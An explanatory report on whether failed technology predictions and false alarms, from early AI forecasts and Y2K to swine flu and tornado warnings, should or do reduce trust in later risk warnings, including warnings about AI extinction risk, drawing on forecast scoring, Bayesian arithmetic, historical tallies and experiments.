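# How failed technology predictions affect the credibility of later risk warnings

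## What counts as a failed prediction, a false alarm and a loss of credibility?

People who build, sell or study technology have often been wrong about what it would do. Thinking machines, fusion power and flying cars came late or not at all, and some predicted harms never came. Citizens, officials and fellow experts who remember such mistakes may be less ready to believe later warnings that a technology is dangerous. Disaster researchers use the term "cry-wolf effect", after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, for any fall in trust in warnings, or in response to them, that earlier false alarms cause. Whether the effect exists is still open to debate, according to *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood forecasting.

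In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage in full. The prediction failed, because most areas of intellect were still beyond machines a generation later.

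In the other case, Y2K, engineers and officials warned in the 1990s that computers would misread the year 2000 because programmers had stored years as two digits, and that essential services might fail. The United States spent an estimated $100 billion on the problem. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reported hundreds of computer faults and no serious disruption.

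Minsky's mistake is evidence about how far ahead the AI researchers of his day could see. It is much weaker evidence about whether a thinking machine would be safe, and it would be strange to trust a warning about a dam any less because of it. The quiet New Year of 2000 is harder to interpret. The experts may have exaggerated, in which case people should discount the next warning, or they may have been right and the repairs worked, in which case people should heed it.

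In this report, a promise is a prediction, like Minsky's, that a technology will arrive or bring a benefit, usually by some date. A warning, like the Y2K engineers', is a statement that harm may come, with or without a date or a probability. The two can overlap. In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines able to improve their own design would set off an explosion in science in 1978. A reader who expects such machines to be dangerous would take this as a dated warning. Many warnings about machines that do not yet exist depend on a promise in this way, so a warning can lose credibility when the promise fails.

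### How forecasters score a warning

Weather services have the tidiest method, and research on false alarms mostly borrows it. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that the US National Weather Service uses. Each occasion falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the forecaster warned and whether the event happened. The numbers below come from real tornado forecasts that the American forecaster John Finley published in 1884, as used in *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example by CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre.

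| | Tornado came | No tornado came |
|---|---|---|
| **Finley warned** | Hit: 28 | False alarm: 72 |
| **Finley did not warn** | Missed event: 23 | All clear: 2,680 |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turned out to be false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms, so his false alarm ratio was 72%. Yet he was right on 96.6% of all occasions, because he correctly forecast no tornado on 2,680 of them. When an event is rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is. A critic pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time, even though those forecasts would have been useless.

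The false alarm ratio is easily confused with the false alarm *rate*. EUMeTrain, a European training programme for forecasters, defines the rate as the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions on which nothing happened. Finley's rate is 72 ÷ 2,752, or about 2.6%. Even meteorologists confuse the two, and *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is one team's correction to its own earlier work. The ratio is the more natural measure for the cry-wolf question, because people hear the warnings that are given and have no particular reason to count the times when there was none.

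A forecaster with a high false alarm ratio can still give useful warnings. Most of Finley's tornado warnings were wrong, but tornadoes came on 28% of the occasions when he gave one. That was about fifteen times the overall rate of 1.8%, or 51 of 2,803 occasions.

### Why technology predictions fit the table badly

A tornado warning covers a stated area and period, so anyone can check afterwards whether it was right. Technology predictions are rarely that specific. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, which could be checked. He also said that machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds handle "in a visible future", which sets no deadline. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that intelligent machines would take "five to 500 years", a prediction that can't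 now be proved wrong before 2477.

Even predictions with a date need to be read in context. Simon also wrote, in 1960, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and the line is now often quoted as an example of hype. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. An even more famous forecast, of a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that attributed it to Minsky, who denied saying it. So a list of failures drawn from well-known quotations will probably make the record look worse than it was. It will also leave out cautious forecasts, which people rarely quote.

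A prediction can miss its date without being wrong about the event. Simon's ten years ran out in 1967 with no computer chess champion, but in 1997 an IBM computer beat the reigning world champion in a match. His forecast is a clear case of a missed date, meaning a predicted date that passed without the event, which may still happen later. A missed date refutes the timetable. It also counts against the underlying claim, but only to the extent that the reasons for the timetable were also the reasons for the claim. It would have been a mistake to classify Simon's forecast as permanently false, but too lenient to treat it as merely "not yet" true for thirty years.

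Weather forecasters face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Trainor and colleagues report that, under the official rule, a warning fails if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. A tornado that touches down just after the warning expires, or just outside the warned area, therefore counts the same as no tornado at all. *False alarms and close calls* argues that this scoring misstates both the number of false alarms and the forecasters' ability. The case for a close-call category is stronger for a forty-year forecast about computers than for an hour-long tornado warning.

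Warnings are also usually harder to classify than promises, because people may act on them and prevent the harm. A prevented harm falls in the same cell of the table as a false alarm, since the forecaster warned and nothing happened. Successful prevention then makes the warning look needless, a pattern known as the preparedness paradox. According to Slate, this is roughly what happened after Y2K, when people saw how little went wrong and concluded that the whole thing had been a ruse.

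One remedy is to phrase forecasts as conditionals, of the form "if no action is taken, then ...". *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, suggests this because predictions can change the behaviour they describe and so falsify themselves, and repeated apparent failures would quickly erode trust in the platform. A conditional warning can be true even when the harm never arrives, but it is hard to show that one was wrong. Once people have acted, the condition no longer holds, and a forecaster who was simply wrong can always claim that the action prevented the harm. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what happened in places that did not act. For Y2K, that comparison may cast some doubt on the warnings, since the Senate committee, which judged the American effort justified, also found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

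The table does not work for warnings that civilisation will end. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), a study of forecasts of climate catastrophe, notes that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and that people observe them only when they fail. If such a forecast came true, nobody would be left to record a hit. The number of hits in the formula is therefore always zero, and the false alarm ratio is always 100%, however good the forecasters' reasons were. This does not make the warnings credible, but it means that their past failures alone cannot separate the good ones from the bad ones. The audience has to look at other evidence, such as the reasons given or the same forecaster's record on smaller matters.

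### What there is to lose

Credibility here means how far an audience believes a source because it seems competent and honest. Research on persuasion has long distinguished these two qualities. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* summarizes the classic definitions, in which expertise is a communicator's ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness concerns the motive to tell that truth or distort it for gain. People rate the two separately. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that about 78% thought scientists were qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists were honest.

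A failed prediction could damage a forecaster's perceived expertise or perceived integrity, and the difference matters a good deal. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, showed 137 people in Germany a blog entry about neurology, followed by short descriptions of six possible authors. These included a third-semester medical student, an internationally recognised professor, a neurologist whose colleagues had reported him for withholding results that contradicted his earlier work, and a neurologist who had pledged to publish all his data. The participants rated each man's expertise and integrity on seven-point scales.

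| Author | Rated expertise | Rated integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 3.80 | 4.62 |
| Professor | 6.37 | 4.99 |
| Neurologist who withheld results | 4.75 | 2.40 |
| Neurologist who publishes all data | 5.90 | 5.93 |

People rated the ignorant student much lower on expertise but only slightly lower on integrity. They thought the neurologist who hid his results was both less honest and less expert, though nothing in his description cast doubt on his knowledge. The sample was small, young and well educated, and none of the six men described had made a prediction, so applying these results to failed forecasts is an inference. If it holds, a forecaster loses much less credibility when the audience thinks the forecast was a mistake than when it thinks the forecast was a lie.

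People disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in American counties with recent tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked them to define the term, 41.1% described a reasonable warning of an event that did not happen as predicted. Another 35.2% described a warning without just cause. Some in this second group meant honest errors, such as a spotter misreading a cloud, but others mentioned false information, and one said of the forecasters that "they lied to us". Official scoring would count all of these warnings as false alarms, without distinguishing between them.

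Spillover is a loss of credibility that reaches people, fields or claims other than the source that was wrong. Suppose an engineer had wrongly predicted blackouts for January 2000. People might think less of that engineer. Spillover would occur if they also thought less of software engineers as a profession, doubted that the two-digit date was ever a real fault, or grew tired of expert warnings on any subject. Slate reports a conjecture that the success against Y2K might make it harder to rouse people against global warming. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises a similar concern about AI: if too many alarms turn out to be unreasonable, people may come to see any discussion of whether AI threatens human survival as inflammatory. Neither concern is backed by a measurement.

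Spillover may be partial. In the 68-country survey, trust in scientists and trust in scientific methods correlated at 0.47, so the two attitudes share a little over a fifth of their variation. Many people evidently trust the methods more than the scientists, or the reverse, and so might not blame a field for what one of its members said.

### Belief, action and what people ought to do

Losing trust in a source and ignoring its warnings are separate events, and studies often measure only one of them. The survey in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* asked how competent and honest people think scientists are, and separately how willing they are to rely on scientific guidance in their own choices. Even the second question records only what people say they would do, and their behaviour can differ from their opinions. Trainor and colleagues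 found that people took protective action less often in counties with higher false alarm ratios, but their own impression of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. Someone who distrusts the forecaster may still take shelter for other reasons, such as having a cellar close by or children who are upset.

How people respond to a false alarm is also a separate question from how they should respond. Cologna and colleagues note that studying trust does not imply that trust is always warranted. A drop in trust after a failed warning may be a bias, or it may be a sensible, overdue correction. Consider an official who warns whenever the chance of disaster reaches one in ten, because the disaster would be terrible and the precautions are easy to take. If the chance is usually close to that threshold, nearly nine in ten warnings will be false alarms. Residents who stop listening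 are behaving as the fable predicts, but they are making a mistake, because the official never claimed that the chance was more than one in ten.

Very few studies directly test whether a failed technology prediction lowers belief in a later warning about technology. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from research on weather and hazard warnings, experiments on trust, forecasters' scored records and histories of particular technologies.

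## How much should a failed prediction count against the next warning?

A false alarm is evidence about its source. If a listener puts numbers on what she believed beforehand, she can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how strong that evidence is.

Suppose she knows nothing about a source that issues warnings, and thinks it equally likely to be careful, with 30% of its warnings coming true, or careless, with only 5% coming true. At the start, the chance that the next warning will come true is 17.5%, halfway between the two figures. Even the careful source is wrong most of the time, as people who warn about rare disasters usually are.

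Then the source gives a false alarm. A careful source's warnings fail 70% of the time and a careless source's fail 95% of the time, so the listener should lean a little towards carelessness:

chance that the source is careful = (0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42.4%

chance that the next warning is true = (0.424 × 30%) + (0.576 × 5%) ≈ 15.6%

One false alarm has cost the source about two percentage points. The same calculation, repeated, gives the effect of a longer run of failures.

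| False alarms in a row | Chance that the source is careful | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 42.4% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 6.1% |

After five false alarms, the chance that the sixth warning is true has fallen by slightly less than half, even though the listener is now fairly sure that the source is careless, which most people would call a collapse of trust.

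Hits matter much more than false alarms here. A warning that comes true is six times as likely to have come from the careful source, while a false alarm is only about 1.4 times as likely to have come from the careless one. If the sixth warning came true, the chance that the seventh was true would rise to about 19%, above the listener's starting estimate. Someone who remembers the five false alarms and forgets the one hit will be far too sceptical.

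### When heeding a warning pays

Whether to act on a warning also depends on the losses from heeding it and from ignoring it. If heeding a warning causes a loss C, and prevents a loss L when the warning is true, then heeding it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it is true exceeds C ÷ L. If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. After five false alarms the chance is still 9.5%, so the listener should heed the sixth warning even though she now thinks poorly of the source.

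The listener in this example never has reason to stop listening, because she assumed that even the worst source would be right 5% of the time, and so the chance that the next warning is right can never fall below that. A more suspicious listener might allow a 10% chance that the source is never right, and split the other 90% evenly between careful and careless. For her the chance falls to 4.9% after nine false alarms in a row, and from then on she does better to ignore the source. Giving up on a source can therefore be rational, though it takes a longer run of failures than the villagers in the fable waited for.

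The rule also assumes that heeding the warning prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 10%, and the sixth warning in the example falls just below it.

Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, describes the American swine flu programme of 1976 in detail. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. A major epidemic had followed every earlier new strain, and President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the entire population. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. On those figures, vaccination was worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2% to 3.5%.

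The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after 107 reported cases of a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. By then only 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine. Lawsuits brought the total bill to about $220 million, which raises the threshold to between 3% and 6%. The press treated the affair as a scandal. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong even in hindsight, given what scientists knew and what was at stake, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. But if a hurried campaign would have prevented only a quarter of the losses, the threshold rises to between 13% and 23%, and it is no longer obvious that the evidence from one army base was good enough. One adviser suggested a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared, but the advisory committee never properly discussed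 the idea.

Officials deciding whether to issue a warning also have to consider their future credibility, which the listener in the example can ignore. The sociologist Allan Mazur, who studied past health scares, counts regulators' lost credibility among the harms of acting on a false warning, because it leaves them less able to deal with the next risk.

### What should count for more

Many warnings state a low probability, and a single non-event is almost no evidence against them. Suppose one scientist puts the chance of a disaster next year at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no disaster happens. The first scientist had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second had given it 99%, so both expected it. A listener who began with even odds between the two should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. It would take about two dozen such pairs of forecasts, all followed by no disaster,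 to make the odds ten to one. However, someone compiling a list of failed predictions could include the first scientist's forecast after just one year without a disaster.

The more confident a forecast is, the easier it is to refute. If one forecaster puts the risk of a disaster in a given year at 90% and a rival puts it at 10%, a year without the disaster shifts the odds by a factor of nine in the rival's favour. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. That was a confident claim with a near date, so its failure should have damaged his credibility a good deal. It should have done much less damage to the credibility of a colleague who had called such a famine a serious possibility. A forecaster who says only that a disaster "could" happen loses no credibility when it doesn't, but she also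 tells her audience very little.

Repeated warnings that come to nothing also count against a forecaster, although less than one might think. If one person gives each of ten events a 10% chance and another gives each 1%, and none happens, the evidence favours the second person by about 2.6 to one. That calculation assumes that the events are independent and equally likely, which is often untrue. For example, an engineer might warn that an old bridge may not hold a 20-tonne lorry, then say the same of a 30-tonne lorry and a 40-tonne one. If all three cross safely, the bridge is evidently stronger than she feared, and she should admit it. But each load was also closer to the bridge's limit, so the three crossings are poor evidence about a 60-tonne lorry. Counting them as three wrong predictions would also be a mistake, because she said only that the bridge might fail.

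Evidence that refutes a warning's mechanism counts against the warning more than a year without the predicted harm does, because it removes the reason for the warning. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research indicated that the mechanism in rats is irrelevant to humans, which removed the scientific case for the labels even though no predicted date had passed. This should damage the regulators' credibility much less than the warning's. Hansen and Tickner point out that nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat result would not apply to humans, so the mistake is weak evidence of carelessness.

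It is a worse sign when people keep predicting the same disaster and find a new mechanism each time the old one fails, because the mechanisms were probably never what persuaded them.

When a forecaster misses a date and explains what she got wrong, her audience can judge whether the rest of her case still holds. If she simply names a later date, they should start to suspect that she would have issued the warning regardless of the evidence, in which case it gives them no information.

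### "They have always been wrong"

People who dismiss warnings of catastrophe rarely do this arithmetic. They argue instead that somebody has always been predicting doom and that the predictions have always failed. Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf often mean this. The weakest version of the argument relies on a single example. For instance, the blogger algon33 reports in *the doomers were right* (2025) that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee.

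The coffee example shows only that at least one worry about a new thing came to nothing. Examples of people worrying too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, are just as uninformative on their own. To draw a conclusion from examples, one has to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and that the examples were not picked to suit the conclusion. The examples also need to be accurate. algon33 argues that several fears usually cited as foolish came true. People often cite the fear that machines would put textile workers out of work, but machines did put a great many hand weavers out of work. Even coffee is a doubtful case, because kings disliked coffee houses as places where people plotted against them, and some customers did.

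Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, defends the induction from failed predictions much better than the coffee example does. His *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) traces a century of popular beliefs that technology was about to destroy civilisation. After the First World War people feared ever more powerful weapons. After 1945 they feared nuclear blast, then worldwide fallout, and in the 1980s a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities would block the sun. Industry raised other fears, of overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution around 1970 and of global warming from the late 1980s. The latest fear is AI. Respected thinkers endorsed each of these fears, but civilisation has not been destroyed.

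Landau-Taylor relies on more than the length of the list, claiming that the fears spread in the same way each time, whatever the facts. In this account, scholars first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound as far as it goes. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions and careful caveats. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats. When one proposed mechanism fails, another replaces it, as nuclear winter replaced global fallout. The careful scholars are never publicly shown to be wrong, because they spoke only of scenarios. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, though nobody has conceded the argument.

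If he is right, a society like ours produces a popular belief in a coming apocalypse in every generation, whether or not an apocalypse is approaching. Worry among many intelligent people is then poor evidence of real danger. This is a serious argument, considerably stronger than pointing out that past prophets were wrong.

The induction concerns the popularity of fears and doesn't address the reasons for any particular fear. Landau-Taylor accepts this, writing that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. He also grants that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918. He advises people to insist on a complete argument with no missing steps before believing the latest prophecy. The induction gives no further help to someone who has heard a complete argument, or thinks she has.

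Some predictions on his list are also hard to score as simple failures. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin spoke of the next war wiping out European civilisation, chiefly through air power. In that war bombers burned whole cities and, by Landau-Taylor's own figure, about 7% of Europe's population died. Civilisation survived, so Baldwin's prediction was wrong as stated, but it would be odd to say he had worried about nothing. The predicted pollution disaster didn't happen either, but Palladium credits scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills with solving the problem, and notes that most wealthy countries mandated such improvements during the 1970s. At least part of the predicted harm was therefore averted, which is no evidence that the people who gave the warning were careless.

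Landau-Taylor also overstates the case against at least one mechanism on the list, nuclear winter. He cites the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 and the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke did not behave as the nuclear winter models predicted, but some climate scientists still defend those models.

### Two attempts to count

A fairer test would take a list of warnings that someone else compiled and check how each one turned out. Rode and Fischbeck did something like this for climate forecasts whose dates had passed, and two groups of researchers have tried it for warnings about the health and environmental risks of technology.

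In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur assessed 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, which Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. They included thalidomide, asbestos, oral contraceptives, X-rays and the flavour enhancer MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). With decades of hindsight, Mazur concluded that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a false alarm ratio of about 42%.

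He also looked for features that could have told people at the time which warnings to believe. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a magazine review of the book, warnings more often proved true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference.

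These signs are only tendencies. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), which turned Americans against the pesticide DDT, as a citizen without a post at a research institution. Her warning also came soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Mazur himself says she would have looked unpromising by his criteria.

The count includes only 31 cases, so the true share of valid warnings could lie anywhere between about 41% and 74%, even if the cases were a random sample. But Lawless chose warnings that had caused a public controversy, which leaves out alarms that faded within a week and dangers that nobody warned about.

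Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a suspected danger before the proof is complete, often say that it leads to needless regulation. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find every case that someone had called a needless regulation or a false scare. They found 88. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

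Only four cases passed. Hansen and Tickner's 2013 chapter lists how the whole set came out.

| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only one of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
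| Removing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were swine flu, food irradiation, and an American decision in 1971 to plant extra corn in case of losses from a crop disease, which returned but did far less damage than expected. The chapter concludes that false positives are rare compared with dangers that people ignored.

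The count does not support that conclusion. The 88 cases are accusations collected from the writings of people who thought that regulators overreact. Only four met a strict standard, which shows that those writers were careless. But nobody counted all the warnings, so we can't tell from these cases how often warnings are false. Comparing false warnings with ignored dangers would also require a similar count of ignored dangers.

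The strict definition also leaves out much of what matters for trust. Hansen and Tickner set aside the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism because no government acted on it, but the false warning frightened parents, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. If we drop the unsettled cases and those that depended on a narrow definition or a trade-off, and count all eleven unregulated alarms as false, then 15 of the remaining 43 were false alarms, or about 35%. This overstates the rate, since a few of the eleven, such as the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, did hurt people. Still, it is far higher than the four in 88 found under the strict definition.

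The main published criticism concerns the 28 risks that the team called real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. He says the researchers treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values, and ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. If he is right, the method was bound to find few false positives, however many there were. Hansen and Tickner accept that the sorting is partly subjective and that other analysts might reach somewhat different numbers, but they stand by the overall result.

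Researchers disagree about individual cases. Hansen and Tickner name Mazur as the source for treating mercury in fish and MSG as false alarms, but they class both as real risks. *Resources* calls the 1959 cranberry scare a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner class the evidence as unsettled. If careful researchers still cannot agree after forty or fifty years on whether a warning was false, the public's impression that "the experts were wrong again" also deserves some suspicion.

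Both tallies make it very hard to believe that warnings about technology are always false. It seems reasonable to guess that between a third and a half of the kind of warnings they cover are true. At that rate, almost any serious warning is worth heeding if the precautions are cheap. But the tallies cover harms that scientists can look for in laboratory animals and hospital records, so it would be a mistake to apply Mazur's 58% to a warning that a machine nobody has built yet will end civilisation.

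### Which record is the right one?

Any argument from past cases depends heavily on its reference class, meaning the group of earlier events to which the new one belongs. Warnings about advanced AI might belong with religious prophecies, which have never come true. They might instead belong with warnings about new weapons, or with cases in which a more capable group arrived among a less capable one.

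Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to measure how heavily a failed prediction should count against the next warning. He gathered several reference classes for the chance that AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction, and worked out the probability each would imply. The figures below are for the first fifty years after such AI is invented.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
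|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids and pandemics | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed to threaten extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% |
| Species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.69% |

Someone who wants a low risk estimate can compare AI to asteroids, and someone who wants a high one can point to what humans did to the mammoths. People call this "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff thinks it is still informative because it reveals which comparison a person must rely on to reach a given conclusion. That seems right to me, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over which comparison to use.

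The middle row is the one that bears on the induction, because it takes the record of failed apocalypses at face value. Freitas-Groff starts from a prior that is evenly balanced between extinction and survival, and then updates it on n threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction. The formula comes out as:

chance of extinction from the next one = 1 ÷ (2 + 2n)

After ten harmless inventions, the chance that the next one is disastrous is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. After a hundred, it is about 0.5%. Landau-Taylor's half a dozen or so failed apocalypses would leave about 7%. An unbroken run of failures therefore lowers the probability of the next disaster, but only a very long run brings it near zero. With so few cases, though, most of the 7% comes from the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff suggests treating such figures as upper bounds, since they ignore everything else we know, including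 that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

The rule about heeding warnings is of little help when the possible loss is human extinction. L is then so large that the threshold drops almost to zero, and even a warning with almost no support can meet it. We have to judge how probable extinction is from the particular reasons for the warning.

Critics of AI warnings especially like to compare them to religious prophecy. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that inherited religious stories may be distorting secular judgements, and that the philosopher Toby Ord overrates the danger from AI as a result. The resemblance is real, and it would help explain why the idea that AI is dangerous attracts people. But people can be drawn to a true idea for bad reasons, so the resemblance is only a reason to check the argument with extra care.

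### Forecasts that leave no survivors

Another reply to the induction builds on Rode and Fischbeck's point that people observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. The blog post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that a long record of such failures should not reassure us, since we would see the same record however dangerous the world was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this selection effect "anthropic shadow", and argue that it also leads people to underestimate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

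A commenter under the post raises a good objection. In the commenter's example, someone flips a biased coin many times next to a blue tile. If heads ever comes up, there is some chance that somebody paints the tile red. People who end up with a blue tile will, on average, have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. But a person who has counted the heads should not raise her estimate of the bias because her tile is blue, since the tile's colour depends on the coin only through the heads. In the same way, once we know that no catastrophe has happened, being alive to notice should make no difference to our estimate of the risk. The blogger answers that the cases differ, because a person can look at a red tile but nobody can observe her own extinction. The commenter agrees that this is a difference but does not see why it should change the calculation.

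Whether humanity's survival counts as evidence against forecasts of extinction is still disputed, but the answer makes only a small difference. Suppose ten such forecasts have failed, and that one view gave each a 10% chance of coming true while another gave each a 1% chance. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it favours the 1% view by about 2.6 to one, which is a weak reason for comfort. If the anthropic argument is right, survival favours neither view and gives no reason for comfort.

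The argument also applies only to forecasts of total extinction. Mass starvation in the 1970s, flooded coastal cities and a poisoned countryside would all have left many survivors to record them. So would a disaster that nearly ended humanity, and another commenter notes that our history seems to contain few near misses of that kind, if any. Failed predictions of these lesser catastrophes should therefore count against the people who made them, as any other failed prediction would.

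## What do experiments find when a forecaster turns out to be wrong?

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how much less she should trust a source after a false alarm. To measure how much less people actually trust the source, psychologists and economists have given volunteers forecasts that are sometimes wrong and recorded what the volunteers believed and did next.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did much of the early work, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers of an electric shock, called it off, and then warned them of another, while tracking signs of fear such as heart rate. The second warning frightened them less, which Breznitz called the false alarm effect. But these experiments measured fear, and people who are less afraid at a second warning may still believe it and act on it.

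### Salting the roads

Later experiments gave people a decision to make. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had students manage a road maintenance company for sixty winter nights and decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Most of the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in full.

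LeClerc varied the number of false alarms by setting the chance of frost at which the computer advised salt to 10% for one group and to 20%, 30% or 40% for the others. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6. He also scored compliance by comparing how often they made the choice that the computer advised with how often students without advice made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means that the advice made no difference.

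| Computer advised salt at | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of frost | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, in line with the fable, but the effect was modest. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.43 points, a little under half the typical spread between students' ratings. Compliance, however, peaked in the middle and vanished at the 40% threshold, where the computer failed to advise salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Reducing false alarms means missing more events, and LeClerc suspects that the misses put people off.

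The students gave the worst advice the highest trust rating, by a small margin. Someone who always followed the computer's advice would have finished with $15,000 at the 20% threshold and nothing at the 40% threshold, so a forecaster who tried to maximise trust in this game would have served the town badly.

Half of the students who got advice also saw the probability of frost. At the 20% threshold, seeing it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that could be chance (p = 0.09). Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without showing probabilities had no reliable effect on compliance, cost or trust. LeClerc concludes that stating the uncertainty does far more good than cutting false alarms. The results support him on decisions but less so on trust, because across all the groups, showing probabilities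 added 0.25 points of trust, less than the 0.43-point difference between the most and the fewest false alarms.

### A firm instruction or a probability

If probabilities help, it may be because they tell people that the predicted event might not happen. Someone told there is a 25% chance of frost has no reason to feel deceived if the night is mild, but someone told only to "salt the roads" may feel she wasted her money. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this idea with 240 students at an American university.

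Each student played a hundred rounds, choosing in each one whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%. A player who knew only this average did best to take the risk when the cost was 75 tokens and to pay when it was 25. Bolton and Katok call this best choice without a forecast the status quo action. They call the opposite choice, which makes sense only if the forecast for that round calls for it, the siren action. The table gives the share of players who took the siren action when it was the better one.

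| What the player saw each round | Cost of 75: paid when paying was better | Cost of 25: took the risk when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 28% |
| A recommendation | 62% | 68% |
| A probability | 88% | 94% |
| Both | 82% | 91% |

Probabilities were much better than recommendations at getting people to change their usual choice. When the usual choice was right, 86% to 87% of people made it with recommendations, compared with 78% to 81% with probabilities.

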